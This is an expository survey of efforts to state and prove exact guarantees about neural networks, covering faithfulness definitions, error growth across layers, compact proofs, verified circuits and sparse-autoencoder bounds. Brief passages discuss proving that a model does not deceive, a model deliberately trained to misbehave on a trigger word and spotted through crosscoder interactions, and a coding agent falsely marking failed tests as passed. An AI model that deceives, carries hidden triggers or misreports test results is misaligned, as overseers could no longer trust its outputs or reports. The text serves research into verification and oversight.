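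A more immediate worry is that current AI systems often fail on ordinary material. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy, who went through them, could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AIs to check that the translations were faithful.

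To catch such errors, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model formalise a statement, translate the result back into ordinary language and formalise it again. A program then checks whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. They tested this on two Texas legal codes and treat equivalence as evidence of a faithful translation. But if the model misreads "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers" and makes no further mistakes, both formal versions will be about primes and will match, so somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

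### What if the account gives the right outputs?

Mathematicians can make that comparison because they already know what Fermat's Last Theorem states, and they can see that allowing zero would make it false. For a neural network, several quite different statements could serve as the theorem.

It helps to treat an account as a small program *E* that takes the same inputs as the network *M*, goes through some steps of its own and produces an output. The least demanding statement is that the outputs agree:

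> For every input *x* in a set *S*, *E*(*x*) = *M*(*x*).

Take the toy network from earlier, whose output is *a* + *b* + 0.1*c*, where *a* = max(0, *x* − *y*), *b* = max(0, *y* − *x*) and *c* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 10). Here are two rival accounts of it:

- **Account A:** the output is *a* + *b*.
- **Account B:** the output is 2*a* − (*x* − *y*) + 0.1*c*.

Account A is the circuit tested earlier, which lacks *c* and gives the right answer only when *x* + *y* is at most 10. Account B gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, because 2*a* − (*x* − *y*) always equals the distance between *x* and *y*. But the network never doubles *a* or subtracts *x* − *y*, and it has a unit *b* that account B leaves out.

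Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement of outputs *behavioural* faithfulness and distinguish it from *explanatory* faithfulness, which also requires the steps to match. They point out that a proof about outputs can be exact but useless. For example, a complete record of the network's calculation on one input formally proves what the network outputs for that input, but explains nothing.

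Choosing *S* is another problem. If *S* is small, a computer can try every input and nobody needs an account. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten pieces each, so any *S* small enough to check this way leaves out nearly everything the model could encounter.

Many people would settle for a statement about accuracy:

> If *x* is a random input from a distribution *D*, then *M*(*x*) is correct with probability at least *p*.

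Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for some small networks. Suppose the toy network measures distance, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true distance. The network is correct on exactly 94 of the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, and all six failures occur when both numbers are 7 or more. Someone who wanted the network to fail could enter 9 and 9 every time, and it would always be wrong despite being correct on 94% of the pairs. Such a bound also requires a definition of "correct", which is easy to give for distances but hard for legal advice.

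### Agreement under interventions

Ablation is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to a network's input or inner workings. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by whether an account predicts the effects of such changes. They complain that most earlier work either described faithfulness loosely, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or identified it with particular tests. Their central condition is:

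> For every intervention in a family *I*, the predicted change in the output differs from the actual change by at most ξ.

The prediction must be made from the account alone, without running the altered network. They also require *I* to contain only changes that training has prepared the model for. A model never trained on text with missing words may respond oddly when someone deletes a word, and its response would then reveal little about the word's normal role.

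This statement is precise and can hold exactly. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trained a language model called Steerling-8B to route its predictions through named concepts. The model's output score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that belongs to no concept. Someone who removes a concept's contribution therefore knows in advance how much the score will change, and ξ is zero.

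But whether an account passes depends on which interventions *I* contains. Suppose *I* consists of setting *a* or *b* to zero in the toy network. Account A correctly predicts that the output will fall by the value of whichever was set to zero, so it passes with ξ = 0 on every input, although it omits a third of the network. Account B fails because it implies that setting *a* to zero lowers the output by twice as much as it does, and that setting *b* to zero has no effect.

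To guard against omissions, Madsen and colleagues also require the account to cover at least a stated fraction of the prediction and report the remainder. This would expose the missing *c*. They do not present the result as a complete explanation, and say their guarantee applies to particular questions about a model's output, not to every neuron.

### Matching the internal steps

A more ambitious statement is that the account goes through the same steps as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which the account's intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, for inputs from a distribution *D*. To turn "closely" into something that a computer can check, someone has to choose a measure of difference *d* and a tolerance ε:

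> At every layer, the average over *D* of *d*(the account's values, the network's values) is at most ε.

The choices can change which account is more faithful. Suppose *d* is the size of any activation that the account leaves out, so that account A has an error of *c* and account B has an error of *b*. Account A is more faithful over the whole numbers from 0 to 9, but account B is much better over those from 7 to 9. The table lists these figures beside the earlier tests.

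| Test | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs when *x* + *y* ≤ 10 | passes | passes |
| Same outputs on all inputs | fails | passes |
| Same response to setting *a* or *b* to 0 | passes | fails |
| Average activation left out, numbers 0 to 9 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Average activation left out, numbers 7 to 9 | 6.00 | 0.44 |

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make these choices explicit. Their definition requires each component's description to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, with an error of at most ε as measured by *d*. The user chooses *d* and ε. The requirement rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component.

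They also doubt that layers are the right units to compare. A network's designers decide how many layers it has, and the same computation can often be spread over more layers or squeezed into fewer. Some circuits that researchers have found span several layers. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a step before they can ask whether the steps match.

An account can also match the network perfectly by copying it, since the network's own list of operations has an error of zero. To exclude such copies, Gauderis and colleagues look for the *shortest* account that stays within the tolerance. They admit that the length of an explanation depends partly on who has to understand it, so they use a substitute that a computer can measure.

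Too much freedom in matching causes the opposite problem. Researchers usually need a rule for translating the network's activations into the account's terms, and with a flexible enough rule they can find almost anything. For instance, when *x* + *y* is more than 10, the formula ((*c* + 10)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4 recovers the product *xy* from the toy network's activations. The multiplication happens in the formula, since the network never multiplies its inputs.

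Interventions don't entirely remove this difficulty. In the formal framework of *causal abstraction*, a simple program explains a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Gauderis and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and others that any high-level explanation can be mapped onto any network unless one assumes that the network represents things linearly. Without that assumption, the statement that an explanation matches the network is precise and true, but it is also true of a completely different explanation.

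### The absence of deception

People who worry about advanced AI often want a different sort of assurance, for instance that a model is not deceiving them. The form of the statement is simple:

> For every input *x*, *M* does not deceive anyone on *x*.

The word "deceive" is hard to define. It can't just mean saying something false, because the model may be mistaken. A better definition would be that a model deceives someone if it asserts a claim, represents that claim internally as false, and asserts it in order to make the person believe it. Each of these three conditions then needs its own definition.

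Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations "represents" a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Researchers can test for all three, but they have to decide how much information and how much use are enough. Applying "in order to" requires a theory of what it means for a network to have a goal, and the listener's belief is outside the network. People would also have to agree about borderline cases, such as a model that bluffs at poker or writes dialogue for a liar in a novel.

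In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of difficulty natural. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, but they observe that functions that are meaningful to people are hard to describe mathematically.

A researcher could avoid the problem by finding a proxy. Suppose someone trains a sparse autoencoder on a model and labels one of its latents "deception", because it becomes active when the model writes lies. They could then try to prove:

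> For every input in *S*, the "deception" latent stays below 0.1.

Every term in this is exact, and a computer might be able to verify it, but the computer would check only the number, not the label. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, so an account may correctly predict what happens when somebody edits the variable while describing it incompletely. Similarly, the "deception" latent might respond to fictional lies and miss strategic ones, or the model might produce a lie without using this latent. The proof would still be valid, but someone who took the label at face value would believe more than it established. Something similar happened with the undefined number *r*, where Lean verified a sentence whose words had changed their meaning.

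Showing that something is absent from a model also requires more coverage than explaining something the model does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes mechanistic explanations as always relative to a particular behaviour and a distribution of examples. An account of how a model answers ordinary questions may be excellent on those terms and still miss deception, which might appear only on rare inputs. An account that leaves 5% of the computation unexplained cannot rule out deception either, unless there is a separate reason to think that the deception could not be in that 5%.

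### Has anyone defined the target?

Interpretability researchers have noticed that their field lacks an agreed goal. Gauderis and colleagues write that the objective of interpreting neural models is "rarely specified", which leaves it unclear what counts as a valid explanation. Simon and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies more on people's judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical principles.

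Definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ on whether people must be able to understand an account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, so an account too large for anyone to read would probably fail by definition. *From Approximation to Emergence* instead requires a description that points to particular components, fits together into a circuit, predicts new examples and survives tests by intervention. An unread account could in principle meet all of these requirements.

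Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network an explanation should describe and how to judge the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that methods differ in what they explain, from single neurons to sparse features, and that sparse features are not a unique way of dividing up a model's activity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to the standard definition of causal abstraction because it gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas explanations seem to vary in quality and completeness.

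Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined because a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its computations over learned representations. They call an idealised version of this the *ur-explanation*. An account of the network is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, so it can be right or wrong.

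Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that the ur-explanation is real. Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason similarly that a network that handles new data well has probably captured some real structure in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network, reasoning that an account that predicts the activations at every layer and under interventions has probably captured the network's actual mechanism.

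This is a good reason to think that there is something in the network to discover, but a weaker reason to conclude, as they do, that only one description of it is correct. Two accounts with different levels of detail could both make successful predictions without either success being a miracle. Still, the fact that sparse features are not unique doesn't refute their conclusion, since researchers may just have poor tools for finding the right ones.

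Their qualifications bring them close to the sceptics. They endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one also needs a given way of measuring precision. Both choices depend on what the interpreter wants to do, so their definition is a template. Once someone specifies the inputs, the measure and the tolerance, whether an account meets the standard is a matter of fact. Until then, two careful people can reach different verdicts on the same account without either being mistaken.

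### A difference of degree or of kind?

Most of these statements seem to differ from mathematical ones only in degree. A claim that two quantities differ by at most 0.01 is as exact as any theorem, and a proof assistant could handle it. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a formal statement captures what they meant, and for the classification of finite simple groups that judgement covers thousands of lines of definitions.

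Mathematicians have turned vague ideas into exact ones before. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition of what it means for a function to be computable. The definitions looked very different but covered the same functions, which is much of why people accepted them. The proposed definitions of faithfulness disagree even for a network with three units, where account A passes the intervention test but fails on outputs, and account B does the reverse. Researchers might still agree on a standard, but it would be more like an engineering standard chosen to suit a purpose than a discovery of what faithfulness is.

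With deception, the difference is closer to a difference in kind. Choosing a tolerance can't turn a statement about activations into a statement about what a model is trying to make someone believe. People would first have to agree on what deception is in a machine, and then on which facts about the network constitute it.

People can still write down narrower statements that they want proved. A factory might need a guarantee that a network never sets a valve above a certain pressure. A software company might need a guarantee that a coding agent never marks a test as passed when the log records a failure. Both are exact statements about inputs and outputs. A proof of either could use any valid argument, just as a Lean proof of a theorem need not follow the written proof. A mechanistic account might help somebody find the proof, but it would not have to be the only correct account or have accurate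 labels. People need a unique account with accurate labels when they want to know what a model represents or why it produced a particular output, but they do not yet have an agreed statement to check for these questions.

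## Exact steps, approximate explanations and the growth of error

If researchers accept explanations of a network that are accurate only to within some tolerance, the errors can add up when they chain those explanations together. For example, in a list of numbers where each is within 0.01 of the one before, the first and the hundred-and-first can differ by 1. People checking a proof in Lean don't have this problem, because the steps of a proof combine without loss.

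An account of a network contains such a chain because each layer works on the previous layer's output. If the account is slightly wrong about every layer, it can be much more wrong about the final output than about any single layer.

### How error grows from layer to layer

Suppose we replace each of a network's *N* layers with a more readable one, then run both networks on the same input. Let *eᵢ* be the difference between their activations after layer *i*.

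Part of this difference is new. Even if both networks reached layer *i* with the same numbers, the replacement would get its output slightly wrong, by at most some amount δᵢ. The rest comes from earlier layers. Their errors mean that the two networks reach layer *i* with different numbers, and the layer may stretch that difference. A layer's *Lipschitz constant*, *Kᵢ*, is its maximum stretching factor: two outputs of the layer are never more than *Kᵢ* times as far apart as the inputs that produced them. Adding the two parts gives an inequality that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses to build proofs about language models:

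> *eᵢ* ≤ *Kᵢ* × *eᵢ₋₁* + δᵢ

Both networks start from the same input, so *e₀* = 0. For three layers, applying the inequality repeatedly gives:

> *e₁* ≤ δ₁
>
> *e₂* ≤ *K₂*δ₁ + δ₂
>
> *e₃* ≤ *K₃K₂*δ₁ + *K₃*δ₂ + δ₃

The pattern continues for any number of layers. The total error is at most the sum of each layer's own error multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the layers after it. Here is what that means for ten layers with an error of 0.01 each:

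| Assumption | Error after ten layers |
|---|---|
| Every layer halves differences | at most 0.02 |
| No layer stretches differences | at most 0.10 |
| Every layer can stretch them by 10% | at most 0.16 |
| Every layer can double them | at most 10.23 |
| No layer stretches them, and the errors are independent | typically about 0.03 |

An error of 10.23 can actually occur. Suppose each original layer doubles its input, and each replacement layer doubles its input and adds 0.01. If the input is 0, the original network outputs 0 after ten layers. The replacement network produces 0.01 after the first layer, 0.03 after the second, 0.07 after the third and 10.23 after the tenth.

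The figure of 0.03 applies if the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, so that they partly cancel. Their typical total then grows with the square root of the number of layers, and 0.01 × √10 is about 0.03. The total could be larger, because all ten errors could have the same sign on some input, and an adversary could search for that input.

Whether an error matters depends on how close the network's decision was. If the highest-scoring word leads the next one by 2, errors of less than 1 in each score cannot change the winner. If each of ten layers can double an error, every replacement must be accurate to about 0.001 to guarantee that the final errors stay below 1. With a hundred such layers, the required accuracy is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

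Stretching is hard to rule out in language models because a layer usually adds its result to its input. If the added part can multiply differences by as much as 0.5, the whole layer may multiply them by as much as 1.5, unless someone can show that the two parts offset each other.

### Turning an account into a theorem

A small network trained on a simple task can show how much of an explanation survives this kind of strict treatment. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network was a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the design behind language models, with a single attention head, which sets how much weight each number gets. On average, the networks were right on 99.92%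 of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The mechanistic account is short. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer, then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. For the list 5, 20, 41, 12, nearly all the weight goes to 41. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

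Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy is at least *b*". Their proofs have two parts:

- a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a number *b*;
- a general argument that, for every network of this design, the program's number is never higher than the true accuracy.

People write and read the general argument once. A computer then runs the program on the weights of each network. Appel and Haken's proof had a similar division between an argument that people could follow and a calculation that they could not.

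The most obvious program runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

To save work, Gross and colleagues used the fact that the output depends on a weighted average of what each number contributes. Suppose the network correctly answers 41 for the list 5, 5, 41, 12 and for the list 20, 20, 41, 12. If it also passes a few similar tests, it must be right about 5, 20, 41, 12, because the average for that list lies between the averages for the other two. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of values that can appear in a list.

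They also tried 100 *sub-cubic* proofs, which avoid even this many cases by relying on more of the account. With the other two, that made 102 strategies. Here are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic, best version | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, one-pattern approximation of attention | 0.675 | 2²² |
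| Sub-cubic, crude bound on a minor component | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points below the brute-force figure, using about four million times less computation. The difference in computation grows with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

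The last row is a *vacuous bound*, a guarantee that is true but too weak to be useful. It guarantees only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, while a network that ignored its input and always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time. The bound is this weak because of one component, which passes information about the last number straight to the output. The component hardly affects the network's answers, but the proof had only a crude limit on what it might do.

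### Why small errors ruin the bound

A proof can lose accuracy even when the network is fully known. Suppose the lead of the correct answer is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number *y*. The parts are 10 and 0 when *y* is 1, and 0 and 10 when *y* is 2, so the lead is always 10. But a program that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets a total of 0, because it has in effect let *y* be 2 in the first part and 1 in the second.

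Gross and colleagues found a partial remedy. Before taking the minimums, they average one part for each value of *y* and move that average into the other part. In this example, this recovers the full 10. In their best sub-cubic proof, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 without noticeably increasing computation.

Gross and colleagues could not repair a different kind of loss, which they call "compounding structureless errors". The attention head's weighting depends on the product of four tables of numbers. This product has one dominant pattern, around 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But multiplying the tables takes time, so they tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each table first. The error in each table was small, but they had no description of how the four errors would interact, so the proof had to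 allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

This is the difference between 0.03 and 10.23 in the earlier calculation. Multiplying the tables shows that the errors stay small, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short description, or at least none that people could understand, of why the noise in a network does not build up. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. ARC, which funded their project, argues that proof is too strict a standard for explanations.

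The cubic proof establishes a lower bound on the network's accuracy, not the truth of the mechanistic account. Its general argument holds for any network of the same design, including one that finds the largest number in some other way. The account helped people find a program that computes a good bound. There is some evidence that the quality of the account matters, because networks with a more dominant attention pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type. But a network could have a high guaranteed accuracy even if nobody has described its mechanism.

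The proofs also treat weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Gross and colleagues expected existing methods to handle the rounding and left it for later. A proof assistant would need that step to verify a theorem about the network as it runs.

### Two accounts of the same network

If an account helps to produce a tight bound, comparing bounds might help to choose between accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), on a disagreement about networks that compose permutations.

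Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, and performing one shuffle after another always has the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same result. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed that the neurons sort shuffles into families, called cosets, and use them to rule out wrong answers. For example, one coset might contain every shuffle that moves the second object to the fourth position.

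Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In their account, the network represents each shuffle as a movement in four-dimensional space that swaps five evenly spaced points among themselves. Different neurons handle different pairs of points, and their combined output is highest for the correct shuffle.

To test an account, they wrote a program called a verifier, which receives the network's weights and the account and returns a guaranteed accuracy. It must never return too high a number, even if the account is false, because otherwise an account could simply assert that the network is always right. The verifier does the following:

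1. It builds an idealised network that works exactly as the account describes.
2. For each pair of shuffles, it finds a lower limit on how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It finds an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the correct answer leads by 5 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the verifier does not count the pair, although the network may well be right about it.

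They ran the verifiers on 100 trained networks, all essentially perfect at the task. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took, but it also gave 0% for roughly half of the 100.

They inspected the failures and found that 45 networks lacked structure that their account requires. Some had no neurons for certain pairs of points. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the other 55 networks and practically zero for these 45. So the verifier detected real gaps in their understanding, which an average over all the networks might have hidden.

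An ordinary intervention test was less discriminating. Stander's group had supported the coset account by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations in a network that the coset account could not describe correctly, and the results still favored the account. Those results alone would not have revealed that it was wrong.

A guarantee of 0% is nevertheless weak evidence against an account. The neurons in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined do have the coset pattern, so the coset account is partly right. But it leaves out too much to support a higher guarantee, because a proof must assume the worst about everything the account does not mention. People also have to turn an informal account into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this step is itself informal. A better verifier might have proved a higher guarantee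 from the same account.

A tight bound is better evidence that an account follows the network's steps, but it isn't conclusive either. Account B of the toy network gives the right output for every input without following those steps, and a valid proof about outputs could still use it. Such an account is harder to construct for Wu's verifier, because it has to assign a role to every neuron.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also uses the dispute over shuffles as its opening example, and compares four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider proofs of this kind promising because the proofs take many of the criteria into account. Jaburi had worked on the shuffle networks, but there is a good independent reason to agree. Judging an account by both the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound penalises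 a complete copy of the network, which gives a tight bound but saves no computation, and an empty account, which is short but proves nothing.

### Could software write the proofs?

Wu and colleagues had to design their verifier by hand for a particular task, as Gross and colleagues had done. So did Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, who in 2024 obtained bounds for a network that does clock arithmetic. Nobody could design a verifier by hand for every behaviour of a language model.

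*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a more general recipe, which starts from a *crosscoder*. This is a replacement network like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reconstructs the activations at many layers from a single set of latents. A procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would apply to any model that has a crosscoder. The proof applies the inequality for *eᵢ* layer by layer, and at each layer it needs a bound on the new error.

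Much of that error arises because features interact. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, *s*), where *s* is the sum of the active features' contributions. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1. A proof that uses only the larger contribution would predict 3. Adding up the sizes of the ignored contributions gives a bound on the error, which here is exactly the true error of 2. But this works well only if the ignored contributions are small. In a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for an average of just 30% of the total at each neuron.

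Penalising the crosscoder during training for spreading a neuron's input over many features raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% increase in reconstruction error. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer, the penalised crosscoder still recovered 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

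This is useful progress, but it hasn't produced a guarantee for the whole model. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, which processes each word separately, but the researchers expect them to be vacuous for the model as a whole. They have no complete treatment of attention, which moves information between words, or of layer normalisation, a rescaling step. They also expect that better bounds will require longer proofs.

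The failed proof still had a useful by-product. The researchers trained a version of the model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appeared. They found unusually strong interactions at the trigger, even though the crosscoder had seen no examples of the misbehaviour in training. The size of an error term may therefore help people find unusual computations even when the term is too large for a guarantee.

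### Circuits with provable guarantees

Another approach is to prove something about the account itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in networks that classify images. Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a circuit that agrees with its network on every image in the sample may disagree after a tiny change to one of them. Hadad and colleagues therefore require agreement throughout a continuous region:

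> For every input *z* in a region *Z*, the circuit's output on *z* differs from the network's by at most δ.

The region might consist of every image whose pixels all differ only slightly from those in a given photograph. There are too many such images to test one by one, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy in which only the circuit is active into one larger network that gives both the same input. They then use existing verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

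To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time. If the software can still prove agreement, the component stays out, and otherwise they put it back. They compared the results with circuits from the same procedure using sampled inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
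|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold throughout their regions by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which suggests that the usual method was often a few components short of a much stronger result. But the sampled circuits took less than a second to find.

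Because a circuit's score depends on the ablation method, Hadad and colleagues also prove guarantees that a circuit stays within δ for every value the excluded components could have on inputs from a region. Of the circuits found by setting those components to zero or to an average, 33% to 63% met this standard, depending on the images and the method.

Even perfect agreement does not identify a unique circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, which are each 0 or 1. Six components compute the following:

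- *v₁* = *x₂*
- *v₂* = *v₃* = *x₁*
- *v₄* = *v₅* = 1 if *x₁* and *x₂* differ, and 0 otherwise
- *v₆* = 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components equal 1, which works out to *x₂*. The circuit containing only *v₁* has the same output on every input, and so does the circuit containing *v₂* and *v₄*. The two circuits share no components, and neither contains an unnecessary one. In practice, too, researchers who use different settings often find different circuits for the same behaviour.

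Adding an unnecessary but correct lemma to a proof never makes the proof invalid, but in this example, adding *v₂* to the circuit that contains only *v₁* makes its output wrong whenever *x₁* is 1. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions under which enlarging a faithful circuit always keeps it faithful. Without such conditions, adding more of the network to a correct circuit may make it incorrect.

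These guarantees depend on verification software that cannot yet handle the most advanced models. The circuits in the experiments have at most a few dozen components, and each guarantee covers a limited set of images and the inputs close to them.

### Guarantees for parts of language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to language models, including GPT-2 and four newer ones with up to 2.6 billion weights. They wanted to know how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can be from the part of the model it stands in for. Their definition resembles the one for circuits. A replacement is *δ-equivalent* to the original at some layer if:

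> For every activation *h* in a region *H*, each number in the replacement's output differs from the corresponding number in the original's output by at most δ.

For a sparse autoencoder, the "original" is *h* itself, and for a transcoder it is the output of the model's MLP at that layer.

To choose the region, Ladner and Althoff reword a sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, record the activations for each version, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must then account for every point in the box, including points that no actual sentence produces.

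Ladner and Althoff's method calculates limits on the difference between the outputs of the original network and its replacement, using whole sets of numbers at once. Suppose *x* lies between 1 and 3, the original computes 2*x*, and the replacement computes 1.9*x*. The original's output is between 2 and 6, and the replacement's is between 1.9 and 5.7. Based on these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 4.1. But both calculations use the same *x*, so the difference is 0.1*x*, which is at most 0.3. The method keeps track of this shared input and calculates limits on the difference directly, rather than comparing the two ranges.

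The method gives an upper limit on the worst error in the box. A search for bad points gives a lower limit, since any error it finds is real. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the upper limit was typically below 1, comparable to how much the changes in wording altered the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers. The rise in the lower limit means that the autoencoders are less accurate there, and that the verifier is not merely overestimating their error. Ladner and Althoff found the same trend in the other models, and they doubt that the replacements for GPT-2's later layers are accurate enough to interpret.

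They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty for large worst-case errors. The certified limit fell by about 90%. The average number of latents active on an unaltered sentence also fell, from 74 to 14, so the improvement did not come from using more latents. Reconstruction of unaltered sentences became slightly worse.

Even after retraining, the 90% reduction left a median certified limit of about 50, which is large given that the typical box extended only 0.69 from its centre in any direction. For one such box, a "replacement" that ignored its input and always output the centre would never be wrong by more than 0.69. It would be useless as an explanation and would need a different centre for every sentence, but it shows how loose a limit of 50 is.

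The limits also grow quickly with the size of the region. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff let every number in the activations vary by the same amount:

| Allowed variation | Median limit, original autoencoder | Median limit, retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

These boxes are harder than the ones from reworded sentences, in which most of the numbers vary much less than the maximum. Retraining helps for all but the smallest box. Still, a fivefold increase in the allowed variation, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the limit for the retrained autoencoder about 190-fold.

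This makes it difficult to join the layers together. Each guarantee covers a single layer, and Ladner and Althoff obtain each layer's box from recorded activations. To cover a whole model, someone would have to prove that every output from one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff report that the present boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Larger boxes would solve that problem but make the error limits much worse. Running the replacements one after another would require still larger boxes, to make room for the errors of earlier replacements.

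Ladner and Althoff suggest several ways to narrow the gap, such as giving the verifier more time and retraining the model so that its layers respond less to small changes. Such retraining would lower the Lipschitz constants, and it might help more than improving the explanation. It would mean choosing a model partly because people can prove things about it.

People who use an autoencoder to monitor a model care more about which features it reports than about the error in its output, and the guarantees for those features are even weaker. Of the 20 most active features on the original sentence, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three would stay in the top 20 throughout the box, even after retraining. This is partly due to the model itself, since even the smallest changes in wording altered GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. A faithful explanation ought to change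 when the computation does, so an autoencoder that reported the same 20 features for every input would be useless despite being perfectly stable.

### What the theorems certify

Lean checked the steps that Ladner and Althoff added to the standard verification method. A theorem with an error term can therefore be as certain as any other. But proving that the error is at most 50 does not make it small, and a better checker would not reduce it.

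The existing theorems also fall into two groups that nobody has combined. Those of Gross and Wu and their colleagues cover every input to a whole network, but only for tasks where people already know the right answer, and they certify the network's accuracy rather than an explanation of it. Those of Hadad, Ladner and their colleagues certify that a circuit or a replacement matches the original, but only near chosen inputs and, in language models, for one layer at a time. An unread explanation of a language model would need a theorem that covers every input to the whole network and certifies that the explanation matches it.

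More computing power would help with only part of this. Ladner and Althoff's verifier takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, so checking a million sentences across all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 32 years. A large data centre could do it in a day or less. The result would be 12 million separate guarantees, each covering the surroundings of one sentence at one layer. Nothing would connect the layers, and there would be no guarantee about any other sentence.

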